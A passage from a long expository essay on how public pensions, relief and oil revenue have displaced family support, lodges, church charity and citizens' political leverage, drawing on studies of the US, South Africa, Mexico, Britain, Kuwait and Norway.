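|---|---|---|---|
| In their own household, with relatives besides a wife | 55.4% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| In a relative's household | 16.9% | 15.1% | 4.9% |
| In their own household, with no relatives besides a wife | 21.5% | 39.4% | 73.9% |
| With friends or as boarders | 6.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

More than three-quarters of the decline in living with relatives came from the first row, mainly old men whose unmarried grown children still lived at home. The share of all old men living in a relative's household hardly changed before 1940. It fell steeply among retired men, but the retired, who were likely to move in with a child, also became a larger share of old men. The figures imply that only about a fifth of old men had retired in 1880.

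Costa's findings on veterans support Ruggles on the larger of the two changes, the departure of grown children from their parents' homes. In 1910 retired veterans and other retired men were equally likely to head a household with children in it. Pensions kept fathers from moving into their sons' homes but had no visible effect on whether sons stayed in their fathers' homes. Costa attributes the children's departure to other causes, including couples having their last child earlier and, after 1940, the growth of college education. Wage labour could also have mattered, but she did not test it.

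### Did old people want to live apart?

Costa thinks veterans used their pensions to live apart from their children, and that they had wanted to all along. If two veterans differ only in the size of their pensions, and only the one with the larger pension lives apart from his children, the other presumably lives with his because he can't afford to live separately. An old man quoted in 1922 said "I don't know which of us will hate it the most" when he was about to move in with one of his children.

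Two generations decided whether to live together, but Costa could observe only one of them. A veteran with a good pension might have lived alone because he liked his privacy, or because his daughter no longer felt obliged to take him in. Some advocates of pensions at the time predicted the opposite, that children would be more willing to house a parent who could pay his way. If most old men had wanted to live with their children, and the children's reluctance had been the main obstacle, larger pensions should have led to more shared homes, but they led to fewer. This suggests that few old men were trying to use their pensions to move in with their children, though it doesn't show which generation was more relieved to live apart.

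Costa concludes that social norms had not changed and that higher incomes always increase the demand for privacy. South Africa is a counterexample to the second claim. Edmonds, Mammen and Miller, in *Rearranging the Family Income Support and Elderly Living Arrangements*, used a break in the state pension's benefit formula to separate the effect of the money from other differences between households. They found no evidence that black South Africans used the pension to maintain their independence in old age.

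The preference for living apart may depend on how rich people already are, what a separate home costs, or what the generations do for each other when they live together. A pension lets people act on their preferences, which may differ from place to place.

### How much of a pension the family takes back

Children who help a parent out of affection may give less once the parent needs less, as may neighbours who help for the same reason. A simple model gives the size of the reduction.

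Suppose a daughter earns 100 a month, her father earns 20, and she wants him to have 40 per cent of their joint income. She gives him 28, which brings him up to 48. The government then starts paying him a pension of 10 with money from elsewhere. Their joint income is now 130, and 40 per cent of that is 52, so she reduces her gift to 22. He is only 4 better off because her gift has fallen by 6. In general, if she wants him to have a share *s* of their joint income, she reduces her gift by 1 − *s* for every unit of pension he receives.

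If the government taxed the daughter to pay for the pension, the two of them would still have only 120 between them. She would cut her gift by the full 10, and neither would be better or worse off.

The prediction changes if adult children send money in exchange for a service. A son who pays his mother to mind his children may have to send more once she has a pension, because she can afford to refuse. Albarran and Attanasio (2002) explain in *Do Public Transfers Crowd Out Private Transfers?* that in models of such exchanges, extra income for the recipient can either raise or lower what the family gives.

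South Africa greatly expanded its old-age pension around the end of apartheid. Jensen (2004), in *Do private transfers 'displace' the benefits of public transfers?*, found that each rand of pension reduced the money that children living away sent home by 0.25 to 0.30 rand. Pensioners therefore kept at least 70 cents of each rand, and their children kept most or all of the rest. In the simple model, an offset that small would mean that the daughter wanted her father to have at least 70 per cent of their joint income, and few children can have wanted that. More likely, many children were sending little or nothing to begin with, so had little to cut, or were sending money for other reasons.

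A young migrant worker supporting his parents may well have been poor too, and a pension that let him keep a quarter of a rand for his own family helped both households. The fall in children's support matters more if the pension is meant to help only the old.

Public money can also create new help within families. *Migration, Remittances and Public Transfers* (Sienaert, 2007) follows households in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, from 1993 to 2004. Households receiving public transfers were more likely to have a member migrate, most likely because the money paid for a move they could not otherwise afford. The migrants then sent money home, so public transfers raised private ones on average. This is compatible with Jensen's result if children who had already left sent less money while the pension helped others to leave and start sending it.

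### Cash grants in Mexican villages

Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, gave poor rural families grants for food and for keeping their children at school. Albarran and Attanasio studied 506 villages. Of these, 320 were chosen at random to enter the programme early, and the other 186 joined almost two years later. By late 1998 the average beneficiary household was receiving 250 pesos a month, about a fifth of its income. Most of the money depended on children attending school, so the grants were not quite the same as a pension.

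In the simplest comparison, similar shares of eligible households had recently received help from relatives or friends, about 10.1 per cent in the early villages and 10.5 per cent in the later ones. Among households that received money, those in the early villages received somewhat less, about 305 pesos a month compared with 359 (p = 0.052).

This comparison may hide some of the effect, because about a quarter of the eligible households in the early villages had not yet received any grants. Of these households, 7.9 per cent were getting help from friends and nearby relatives, compared with 4.4 per cent of those with grants. Neighbours may have redirected their help to those without grants. But the households without grants tended to have fewer children and to have joined the eligible list later, so they may have been receiving more help all along.

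Albarran and Attanasio allowed for the missing grants in two ways and estimated that the programme lowered transfers from friends and nearby relatives by about 120 to 150 pesos. They compared this with the average grant and called the crowding out substantial. Their statistical model, a Tobit, places households that received nothing on a scale below zero, according to how far they were from receiving help. The estimate is a shift along this scale, and for most households the shift did not change the money they received. The result therefore does not mean that households lost half a peso of private transfers for each peso of grant.

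In the later villages, about one eligible household in ten received help, and those who received money got an average of 359 pesos a month, which is less than 40 pesos when spread over all eligible households. Even if the grants had ended every private cash transfer, they would have displaced at most about 15 centavos per peso granted. The true offset was probably far smaller, since most of the help continued. The margins of error on the Tobit estimates are also wide enough to include no effect.

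Money from family members who had migrated fell less than money from people nearby. Albarran and Attanasio suggest that people in or near the village knew more about the grants and could adjust what they gave. If so, distance protected some remittances because the migrants had not heard how much their relatives were getting.

Studies of crowding out often report their results in ways that are hard to compare. Albarran and Attanasio cite a 1995 study by Cox and Jimenez, which estimated that public pensions in the Philippines would reduce private transfers by 92 per cent. That percentage is a share of the private transfers, while Jensen's 25 to 30 cents per rand is measured against the pension. If families had been giving an average of 10 pesos and the pension was 100, a 92 per cent reduction would offset only about 9 centavos per peso of pension, which is less than Jensen's estimate.

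### What the children gained

Housing an ageing parent usually means living in the same place, which can hold back a child with better prospects elsewhere. Fetter and colleagues tested whether Social Security freed children from this constraint. The original law covered a janitor at a private firm but not one at a non-profit hospital, who had to wait until the 1950 reforms. Men with similar jobs therefore became eligible at different ages, and some never did. The researchers used the 1930 census to predict when each father would qualify, and linked the census to death records that gave the last postcode where his children had lived. A 1973 survey supplied direct information on incomes.

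Sons whose fathers were more likely to receive Social Security, or to receive it early, were less likely to die where their parents had lived, and they earned more. When a father became eligible ten years sooner, each son gained about $640 a year, or $12,800 in expected present value (in 2000 dollars). The average recipient had 2.3 sons, so the children's total gain probably exceeded the parents' gain from the programme.

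Before Social Security, children supported their aging parents by staying close to home. The usual account of the program as a transfer from young to old leaves this out, though the first generation of recipients did receive far more than they had paid in. Fetter and colleagues consider studies of pensions in South Africa, China, Ghana and Indonesia consistent with their findings.

The study's weak point is its inference that sons moved to better jobs because parents with pensions needed them less. Fetter and colleagues could not observe who cared for whom, or where the sons had lived while their parents were alive. Parents with pensions might also have given their sons money, but the researchers think this could explain only a small part of the gains.

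The burden on adult children was also less widespread than some reformers claimed. Between 1880 and 1920, no more than about 9 per cent of household heads in any age group between 18 and 44 had a parent living with them. Costa found that teenagers with a grandparent at home were more likely to be in school, although reformers had warned that old people in the house would force grandchildren out of school and into work. The reason may be that better-off families were more likely to take parents in.

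### Care and company

Among adult children, Social Security mainly benefited sons, because a pension could replace the spare room or rent money they gave their parents. Daughters more often provided personal care, such as help with washing and dressing, which was harder to buy or which families preferred not to buy. A mother who needed that care might still need her daughter nearby, so a pension could leave the daughter's duties much the same.

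The limits of cash were already clear in American almshouses, the public institutions for the destitute. Many reformers expected pensions to let elderly residents go home. State commissions were more doubtful. They judged 90 per cent of residents over 65 to be physically impaired and thought small pensions would not be enough without help from relatives. Few residents had relatives to turn to, and in Massachusetts 64 per cent had no living children.

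Social Security emptied the almshouses mainly because their residents could not claim benefits. Private nursing homes replaced the almshouses, and a larger share of old people lived in institutions in 1940 than in 1920. For people without children, public money changed who ran the institutions more than it reduced the need for them.

More recent evidence suggests that pensions changed what families exchanged. Fetter and colleagues cite research by Mukherjee (2022) showing that Social Security led parents to give their children more money and children to give their parents less help in kind. Family members still supported each other, but more of the support went from old to young. The reduced help was a loss of care if the parents still needed it, but a gain in independence if they had paid someone else or could now manage alone.

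Company is the hardest of the four to judge, because figures on who lives with whom don't measure how often relatives met or whether they got on better once they no longer had to share a house. A son who moves to another state for a better job will probably see his parents less, even if both sides are glad of the money. But parents and children who live apart can still visit, and cheaper travel and telephone calls made it easier to keep in touch over the twentieth century. Family affection may plausibly grow when it is no longer compulsory, but the studies of pensions and housing offer little direct evidence that it does.

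Families still provided housing, increasingly for the young. *Crowded Nests* followed 11,277 American parents of grown children between 2008 and 2010, during and after the financial crisis. Nearly a quarter had a grown child living with them at some point. In 4.4 per cent of cases a child moved in, and in about 7.5 per cent a child moved out, so these parents' grown children were not generally moving back home.

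The share of old white Americans living with a grown child stopped falling at about 13 per cent in 1990, then rose slightly by 2000. Ruggles finds that young people's opportunities for wage work had been declining since roughly the 1970s, and that young men's relative incomes had fallen sharply. If grown children had moved out because they could find better jobs, a decline in those jobs could lead some of them to live with their parents again, even while the parents still drew pensions.

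## Civic skills and charity: what else declined, and whether it returned

A grown child who loses a job can move back in with parents who are still there. Returning to a closed lodge is harder because somebody has to found it again, and the people who knew how to run it may be dead. If Tocqueville was right that people learn to form associations by practice, mutual aid would be slow to return even after the outside provider withdrew, and former members might have lost political influence too.

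### What members learned

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol asks in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) what happens to a democracy when civic work becomes an occupation instead of something every citizen does. She focuses mainly on federations, national bodies with state branches and local chapters, such as the Odd Fellows, the American Legion (a veterans' organisation) and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. She writes in *Narrowing Civic Life* (The American Prospect, 2004) that these federations taught ordinary people to run meetings, handle money, keep records and join discussions. Members came from different classes, and an active member could rise from local to state or national office. She and her colleagues estimate that between 3 and 5 per cent of American adults held leadership roles in the twenty largest federations in 1955.

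Later groups needed fewer leaders relative to their membership. According to Skocpol's *Associations Without Members*, published in The American Prospect, the General Federation of Women's Clubs had about 826,000 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955, or one club for every 54 women. The National Organization for Women, a feminist group founded in 1966, had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its peak in 1993, or one chapter for every 350 members. If each club or chapter needed a dozen officers and committee leaders, which Skocpol treats as a minimum, the Federation had a leadership post for roughly one member in five and the National Organization for Women had one for roughly one in thirty. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the more than 33 million members of AARP, an association for older Americans, took part in a chapter.

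Many newer groups had no chapters. The founder of Common Cause, which campaigns for government reform, started it with donations from wealthy friends and bought mailing lists to find supporters. Professional staff ran such groups, and some preferred members who sent money "without 'meddling'", in the words of two researchers whom Skocpol quotes.

These figures count chances to learn, and it is less clear how much people learned. Members who agreed to be treasurer may already have been good with money. People can also learn to run a meeting at work, but Skocpol points out that those with more education and income are most likely to. So if the federations taught anyone skills they would not have learned elsewhere, it was probably members with manual or routine jobs.

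The decline in these opportunities also came long after the decline in insurance. The American Odd Fellows had dismantled their sick benefit by the 1920s, and Social Security began in 1935, but Skocpol dates the decline of the big federations to the 1960s. So Americans did not quickly lose their practice in self-government after losing the insurance. But many of the largest federations of 1955 had never been insurers, so their strength that year is little evidence of what happened inside the lodges that had been.

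### Who spoke for the members

Skocpol thinks Americans without much money or education also lost political influence. The American Legion drafted the GI Bill of 1944, which gave generous benefits to veterans of the Second World War, and lobbied for it through its chapters nationwide. It wanted to help veterans, but also hoped to recruit some of the 16 million Americans who had served. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, whose magazine had complained in 1915 that the state was taking over the order's work, later campaigned for Social Security. These organisations evidently did not think public benefits threatened their survival.

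The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, so more causes had advocates. Some of the new groups represented people the old federations had ignored, but the new groups' supporters tended to be well educated and fairly rich. Skocpol cites research by Jeffrey Berry which found that citizens' groups often beat business interests on issues such as the environment, but became less likely over time to join campaigns for redistribution.

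She gives several reasons for the change. The Vietnam War broke the tradition of veterans joining fraternal groups, young people disliked associations with a history of racial exclusion, and more women took paid jobs. A review of her book *Diminished Democracy* (2003) reports that she puts more weight on the departure of local elites, who found advocacy groups a more efficient use of their energy. A lawyer who might once have spent years rising through a lodge could now join the staff of a national organisation or write it a cheque.

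Government contributed to this in a different way from the one Beito describes. As Congress and federal agencies took on more subjects from the late 1950s, groups that wanted to influence them needed lawyers and lobbyists more than chapters. The state therefore changed which kind of organisation was effective, without necessarily replacing anything lodges had offered their members.

### Federations that grew alongside the state

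*A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) found a much closer relationship between government and voluntary associations than one would expect if they were rivals, in which case associations should have done best where government was weak or distant. It identified 46 associations, apart from churches and parties, that had enrolled at least 1 per cent of American men or women at some time before 1940. Of these, 34 had elected leaders at national, state and local levels, like the American government. The Odd Fellows set this pattern when they broke away from the English order and wrote a constitution that echoed the preamble to the US Constitution.

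The Civil War also encouraged people to organise. Both armies relied on local volunteers grouped into state units, and northerners who had learned to organise this way later founded national associations at a faster rate than before. Brookings' *Building Community Top Down or Bottom Up* adds that voluntary groups formed in bursts, one of which came in the 1930s, when the federal government was expanding faster than ever. The new groups included the Townsend clubs, which people joined to demand public old-age pensions.

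This evidence counts against the simplest version of the displacement story, in which any growth of government leaves less for citizens to do. It is weaker evidence against Beito's version, because the nineteenth-century state ran elections, armies and post offices but insured hardly anyone, so it wasn't competing with the lodges in insurance, their main business.

Skocpol and colleagues also traced named groups through directories in eight small cities from about 1890 to 1920 to see which lasted. They classed a group as stable if it appeared in three consecutive directories or in the last two. On average, 79 per cent of churches and 60 per cent of chapters of the largest federations were stable, compared with 30 per cent of chapters of smaller federations and 19 per cent of purely local groups. When a chapter of a large federation was in trouble, the federation's state officers might waive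 some of its dues or ask neighbouring chapters to support it. Many of the failures among the smaller federations were insurance orders that became insolvent before any competition from the government could have hurt them.

### When the associations peaked

In *The Growth of Voluntary Associations in America, 1840–1940* (2000), Gerald Gamm and Robert Putnam counted the groups listed in the directories of 26 American cities. They began from the idea that associations were the nation's "greatest school of self-government". According to Skocpol and colleagues, they found that the number of groups relative to population peaked around 1910, before any of the public programmes that Beito blames. If the decline began then, public insurance cannot have caused it.

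But the number of groups per head may be a poor guide to membership. Suppose a city of 10,000 people has 20 lodges with 50 members each. If the city doubles in size and the average lodge grows to 100 members, the 20 lodges still enrol one person in ten, but the number of lodges per head has halved. British lodges were growing in much the same way, and American lodge membership does not seem to have collapsed in the 1910s either. Fewer lodges per head would still have meant fewer offices to fill per head, so Gamm and Putnam's peak may be a better guide to how many people got practice running a group than to how many belonged to one.

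The sociologist Jason Kaufman dates the decline of associations to just after the First World War, while Skocpol dates it to the 1960s. They disagree partly because Kaufman studied mainly fraternal orders, while Skocpol included veterans', women's and parents' organisations, which grew strongly after 1945. Only her date falls well after the main federal programmes began, and she attributes the decline largely to causes other than those programmes.

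### Whom the orders divided

Kaufman does not regret the decline. For his book *For the Common Good?* (2002), he used directories for 53 American cities to study which groups people joined as well as how many. Harvard Magazine's *Anti-social Societies* gives his example of Boston's 1900 directory, which listed six Odd Fellows branches: two for white men, two for women and two for Black members, one of which was integrated. Kaufman argues that the orders taught Americans to organise by race, sex and creed while workers in much of Europe were organising by class.

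He also blames the orders for helping to defeat public insurance in the 1910s. Members had joined to insure themselves and saw government insurance as "emasculating". If he is right, mutual aid delayed the outside provider, which reverses the usual story. But commercial insurers and many doctors also fought public health insurance, so it is hard to tell how much the lodges mattered. By the 1930s one order, the Eagles, supported public insurance.

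In a review of the book, Beito (2004) praises the research but thinks Kaufman holds the orders to an impossible standard. Unions and political associations excluded Black people and women too, and exclusion from a union could shut a worker out of a whole trade. Kaufman writes that Black Americans had little success with fraternalism, but his study largely leaves out the South, where most of them lived. Beito mentions the Household of Ruth, a Black women's branch of the Odd Fellows with nearly 200,000 members, and Maggie Lena Walker, who led the Independent Order of St. Luke and was probably the first woman to become a bank president in her own right.

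Skocpol and Kaufman describe different features of the same lodges. A bank manager and a plumber could sit together as brothers if both were white men and, often, only if they shared a religion. Skocpol herself says the old federations were usually racist and closed to one sex or the other. Members learned self-government mostly among people like themselves, and they could use those skills for narrow interests as well as broad ones.

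### Church charity under the New Deal

The evidence on whether help returns is better for churches than for lodges, because churches kept accounts and economists have studied what churches did both when government spending rose and when it fell. Church charity differs from mutual aid, but both are voluntary help that a state can replace.

In 1926 American congregations spent more than $150 million on things other than their own running costs, while state and city governments together spent about $60 million on charity. The New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, then spent about $2 billion a year on relief from 1933 to 1939. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) uses the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations to measure how their charitable spending in each state changed between 1929 and 1939.

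The states hit hardest by the Depression might have received more relief and also had poorer churchgoers, so a simple comparison would mislead. Gruber and Hungerman therefore looked for differences in relief that had little to do with need. States got more money if their congressmen had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts federal spending bills. When the committee's Texan chairman died of a heart attack in 1937, relief in Texas fell by 15 per cent the next year, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent elsewhere.

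They estimate that each extra dollar of relief per resident reduced church charity by 5.7 cents per member. About half of Americans were church members, so if all churches behaved like these six denominations, a dollar of relief displaced about 3 cents of charity. People on relief were still about 97 cents better off for each dollar, but the churches lost about 30 per cent of their charity, because it had been worth less than a tenth of the New Deal's relief spending. That loss accounts for nearly all of the fall from $3.27 per member before 1933 to $2.30 afterwards.

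Falling incomes don't easily explain the decline, because giving to charity through churches held fairly steady from 1929 to 1932, as incomes collapsed, and then dropped sharply in 1933. Another test, which used limits on how much some states could borrow to match federal money, gave a larger estimate of about 6 cents in the dollar. That result almost disappears when one of the two Presbyterian denominations is excluded, so the first estimate is more trustworthy. Both estimates use a loose measure of charity that includes foreign missions and payments to church headquarters, and neither covers Catholics.

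### Church charity after the 1996 welfare cuts

Sixty years later, the federal government withdrew some of its help when the 1996 welfare reform made many non-citizens ineligible for benefits. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of poor households receiving Food Stamps (grocery vouchers) fell from 26 to 19 per cent among those headed by a non-citizen, and from 24 to 21 per cent among those headed by a citizen. In *Are church and state substitutes?*, Hungerman (2005) tested whether churches spent more in counties where more non-citizens lived, using yearly accounts from nearly 11,000 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) from 1994 to 2000.

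The churches did spend more. His estimates imply that, compared with a county with no non-citizens, a county where 10 per cent of residents were non-citizens saw welfare spending fall by about $31 per resident, while its Presbyterian churches spent about $12 more per member on local projects. That was a substantial increase on the average of $57 per member, and much of it had appeared by 1997. The church's national assembly had told congregations that year to help those most exposed to the cuts.

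| | New Deal relief, 1933–39 | Welfare cuts after 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in public spending | Increase | Decrease |
| Churches studied | Six Protestant denominations | One Presbyterian denomination |
| Change in church charity per member, for each dollar per resident | 5.7 cents less | 40 cents more |
| Implied change for all churches, per public dollar | 3 cents less | 20 to 38 cents more |

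The last figure is much less certain than it looks. Presbyterians in this denomination made up about 1 per cent of Americans, so the extra spending Hungerman measured replaced less than half a cent of each dollar cut. The rest of the figure depends on assuming that every other church in the country responded as strongly. Even for these congregations, the lower estimate has an error range of about 6 to 34 cents. He also found no clear rise in donations or fall in running costs, so it is uncertain where the churches got the money.

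Gruber and Hungerman suggest that the second response may have been stronger because the cut was much smaller. Churches can replace a sizeable share of a small cut, but they would soon run out of money if the cuts grew. In the counties Hungerman studied, the four main welfare programmes spent an average of about $890 per resident. Assuming that half the residents were church members and that all their churches gave as much as the Presbyterians, church charity came to about $28 per resident. That amount would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to replace the programmes. Gruber and Hungerman conclude that cutting public relief would reduce the total help people received unless churches were many times more efficient than government.

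How churches respond may also depend on who needs the help. In *Diversity and Crowd-out*, Hungerman studied Methodist churches when a court ruling expanded a federal disability programme in 1991. Church charity fell, but almost entirely in places where residents were racially similar. People may give more freely to those who resemble them, which would leave less giving for the state to displace in mixed communities. Churches in those communities would then also be less likely to give more after a cut in state aid, though the Presbyterians did so in counties with many immigrants.

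### The Big Society and the pandemic

Britain tried a broader withdrawal after 2010. David Cameron, the new prime minister, promised a "Big Society" in which volunteers and local groups would take over some of the state's work. His government trained community organisers, gave local groups the right to bid to run council services, and set up a fund to invest in charities and social enterprises. It also cut public spending, and government funding for English councils fell by about half in real terms between 2010 and 2018.

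People did not fill most of the gap. Official surveys found that about 25 per cent of adults in England volunteered through a group at least once a month in 2010–11 and about 27 per cent in 2015–16, though the two surveys were not fully comparable. Volunteers took over several hundred public libraries, but those libraries already had buildings and books. The cuts also reached charities that had relied on council grants, so the government weakened some of the organisations it hoped would replace it. The government also kept the National Health Service, state pensions and sick pay, so people had little reason to found friendly societies.

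The Covid-19 pandemic produced the opposite result. In March 2020, people across Britain set up groups to shop for neighbours who could not go out, collect their prescriptions and phone them. The website Covid-19 Mutual Aid UK soon listed more than 4,000 groups. Most had no formal members, and many began with a leaflet through the door and a group chat. The National Health Service also appealed for volunteers and had 750,000 applicants within days, more than it could find work for.

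The listed groups seem to have been most common in better-off areas. Poorer areas may have relied more on relatives, churches and existing charities, which had no need to register. Nobody kept a reliable record of closures, so the share of groups that lasted is unknown. Some turned into food banks or permanent charities. Many others stopped when lockdowns ended, which was not a failure if they closed because their neighbours could shop for themselves again.

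### Lost skill or lack of need

The pandemic groups are strong evidence against the bleakest version of Tocqueville's fear. After seventy years of the welfare state, British people could still organise urgent help for their neighbours within days. But shopping for a neighbour takes far less organisation than insuring one, which requires building up a reserve, judging doubtful claims and contributing for forty years. Furloughed workers also had unusual amounts of spare time while the state paid most of their wages.

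More demanding kinds of organisation do appear slow to rebuild. The Histadrut took more than a decade to learn to recruit workers after it lost its health fund, and ties in Hyderabad were still missing about two years after the lender left. The Presbyterian churches responded much faster. They already had ministers, budgets and people who met every Sunday, so they only had to change their spending. Capacity therefore seems to return faster where an organisation has survived than where people have to build one, though these cases differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

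There is no direct evidence on whether people could found a new mutual insurer after the state stopped insuring them, because no rich country has withdrawn sick pay or pensions on a scale that would test it. People may have forgotten how to run friendly societies or may have no use for them, and the absence of new ones fits both explanations equally well. Lodge attendance was also low before 1911, so many members may never have had the skills that their grandchildren are supposed to have lost.

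A better test would compare towns that lost the same public benefit, some where lodges had survived as social clubs and some where every lodge had closed. If people had stopped organising only because they no longer needed to, sick clubs should appear at about the same rate in both kinds of town. They should appear much more often in the towns with surviving lodges if people elsewhere had lost the skill.

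## States that do not need their people's taxes or soldiers

The providers in the earlier cases still needed the people they served, as taxpayers, customers or members. A government funded by oil needs its people much less. It can sell the oil abroad, bring in foreigners to do most of the work, and give its citizens schools, hospitals and jobs without taxing them. Political scientists call this a rentier state, after the French word for someone who lives on income from property, and some writers on AI cite it as a warning.

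### Benefits without taxes

Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed it to states whose economies depend largely on payments from foreigners, where the government receives most of the money and only a few people help to produce it. Landlords who live on rents from their own countrymen need productive farmers or firms to pay them, but a state with foreign customers can manage without productive farmers or firms at home. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil brought in more than 90 per cent of government revenue and employed no more than 3 per cent of the workforce.

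In the political part of the theory, a ruler who depends on taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them. Suppose a ruler spends 100 a year. If 90 of it comes from taxes and a third of taxpayers refuse to pay, he loses 30 and has to negotiate with them or use force. If only 10 comes from taxes and the rest from oil, the same refusal costs him about 3. He could also abolish the tax, and then people would have no payment to withhold. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid virtually no taxes were "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

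*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes other ways oil could protect a ruler. He can buy support with jobs and favours, or use his money to stop independent groups from forming, which would deprive people of the practice in acting together that Tocqueville valued. He can also pay for more police and soldiers. People may then want a say in government as much as anyone else but be unable to get it.

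Historians have often traced parliaments in England and France to kings' need for taxes, but this part of the theory is disputed. Boucoyannis (2013), in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*, points out that Americans won representation by overthrowing the British government, not by offering to pay taxes in return for it. Ross cites John Waterbury's view that heavy taxes in the Middle East produced revolts but no pressure for democracy. People can use taxes as leverage only if they are able to withhold them together.

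### Kuwait

Kuwait's rulers had to take more account of the country's merchants before oil than after it. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim began to share the oil money by buying land from leading families, at prices that Beblawi calls "hardly related to market value". By the 1980s citizens got schooling, health care and other services free or very cheaply, and most who wanted a government job got one. Beblawi writes that civil servants in the oil states usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Kuwait still has no personal income tax.

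Foreigners did much of the work. A foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a local sponsor, called a *kafil*, who lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds. Citizenship itself was therefore a source of income. When the government reserved shares in new companies for every Kuwaiti, people who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them, with their citizenship certificates as proof.

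Kuwaitis have had more say in government than the theory suggests. They have elected a National Assembly since 1963, though women could not vote until 2005. The assembly could question ministers and remove them, but the emir chose the prime minister and could dissolve the assembly. Emirs suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986, and Emir Mishal did so again in 2024, for up to four years.

The second suspension of Kuwait's assembly ended after the ruling family came to need its citizens' loyalty. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and took control of its oil wells. That October the family, in exile, promised leading Kuwaitis a return to constitutional government, which foreign governments had also pressed for. Voters elected a new assembly in 1992.

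Kuwait's foreign workers are a harder case for any theory that links influence to being needed. They make up most of the labour force, and the economy would stop without them, yet they cannot vote. An employer can replace one worker with another from abroad, and the government can deport anyone who organises a strike, so no individual worker can use the country's dependence on the group to bargain.

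### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He asked whether countries with larger fuel exports, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later, after accounting for factors including income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. He found that oil exports as large as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to them.

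The evidence on taxes was weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross measured taxes two or three years before democracy instead of one. Taxation seems to explain at most a modest part of oil's effect.

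A larger problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and no list of control variables can cover them all. Economists often use fixed effects to remove every permanent difference between countries, leaving only changes within each one. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this. Either oil had no effect, or it changed too little within countries over 27 years for the method to detect one.

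Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from a much longer period, 1800 to 2006, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), so they could observe many countries before and after oil. They found that as resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to fall in eight and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. A fixed-effects model of 163 countries also gave no sign that oil harmed democracy. They concluded that the earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil.

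Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied, using the same data, that a country's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratized much more. This is a fair objection to the histories of the 53 countries, but it does not apply to the larger model, which included countries without oil and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year.

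Their other objection was about timing. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If the theory is about money in the government's hands, most of the years since 1800 do not test it. The table gives the chance of a transition to democracy in an average year.

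| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or less | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At these rates, a country with little or no oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years from 1981, compared with 29 per cent for oil producers overall and 15 per cent for major ones. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change at some point in the 1980s, Haber and Menaldo's own model also showed oil holding democracy back. The result was clear for every starting year they tried for this change from 1982 to 1990, but uncertain for 1980.

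The timing supports Andersen and Ross's case but does not settle it, because the Soviet bloc also collapsed and democracy spread through Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. Fixed effects remove permanent differences between countries, but not differences in how countries respond to a new event. Gulf monarchies might have resisted democratization in those decades even without oil. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove government control of oil revenue was the cause. The estimated effects are also modest. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between one and five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the choice of break.

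Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) still sees robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That claim is narrower and better supported than the one in the title of his 2001 paper. Andersen and Ross add that other studies find oil has no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

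### Norway

Norway was already a democracy when prospectors found a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969. It had had a constitution since 1814 and governments that answered to parliament since 1884. Nearly all men could vote from 1898, and women from 1913. It also had parties, unions, courts and newspapers that could argue over the oil money. Norway remained a democracy, as did Britain and the United States, which also produced a great deal of oil.

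Ross's estimates suggest that wealth helped too. In his model, an oil field that earns $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Norway was both rich and democratic before it had oil, so its experience cannot show how much each one helped.

Norwegians also chose to keep funding their government through high taxes on wages and spending. From 1996 the state put its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under a 2001 rule governments should spend only about what the fund is expected to earn each year. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public services. Fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent of Kuwait's. Norway is therefore good evidence that established institutions can keep control of a windfall,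 but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government stopped needing its taxpayers, because Norway's government has always needed them.

### Soldiers and votes

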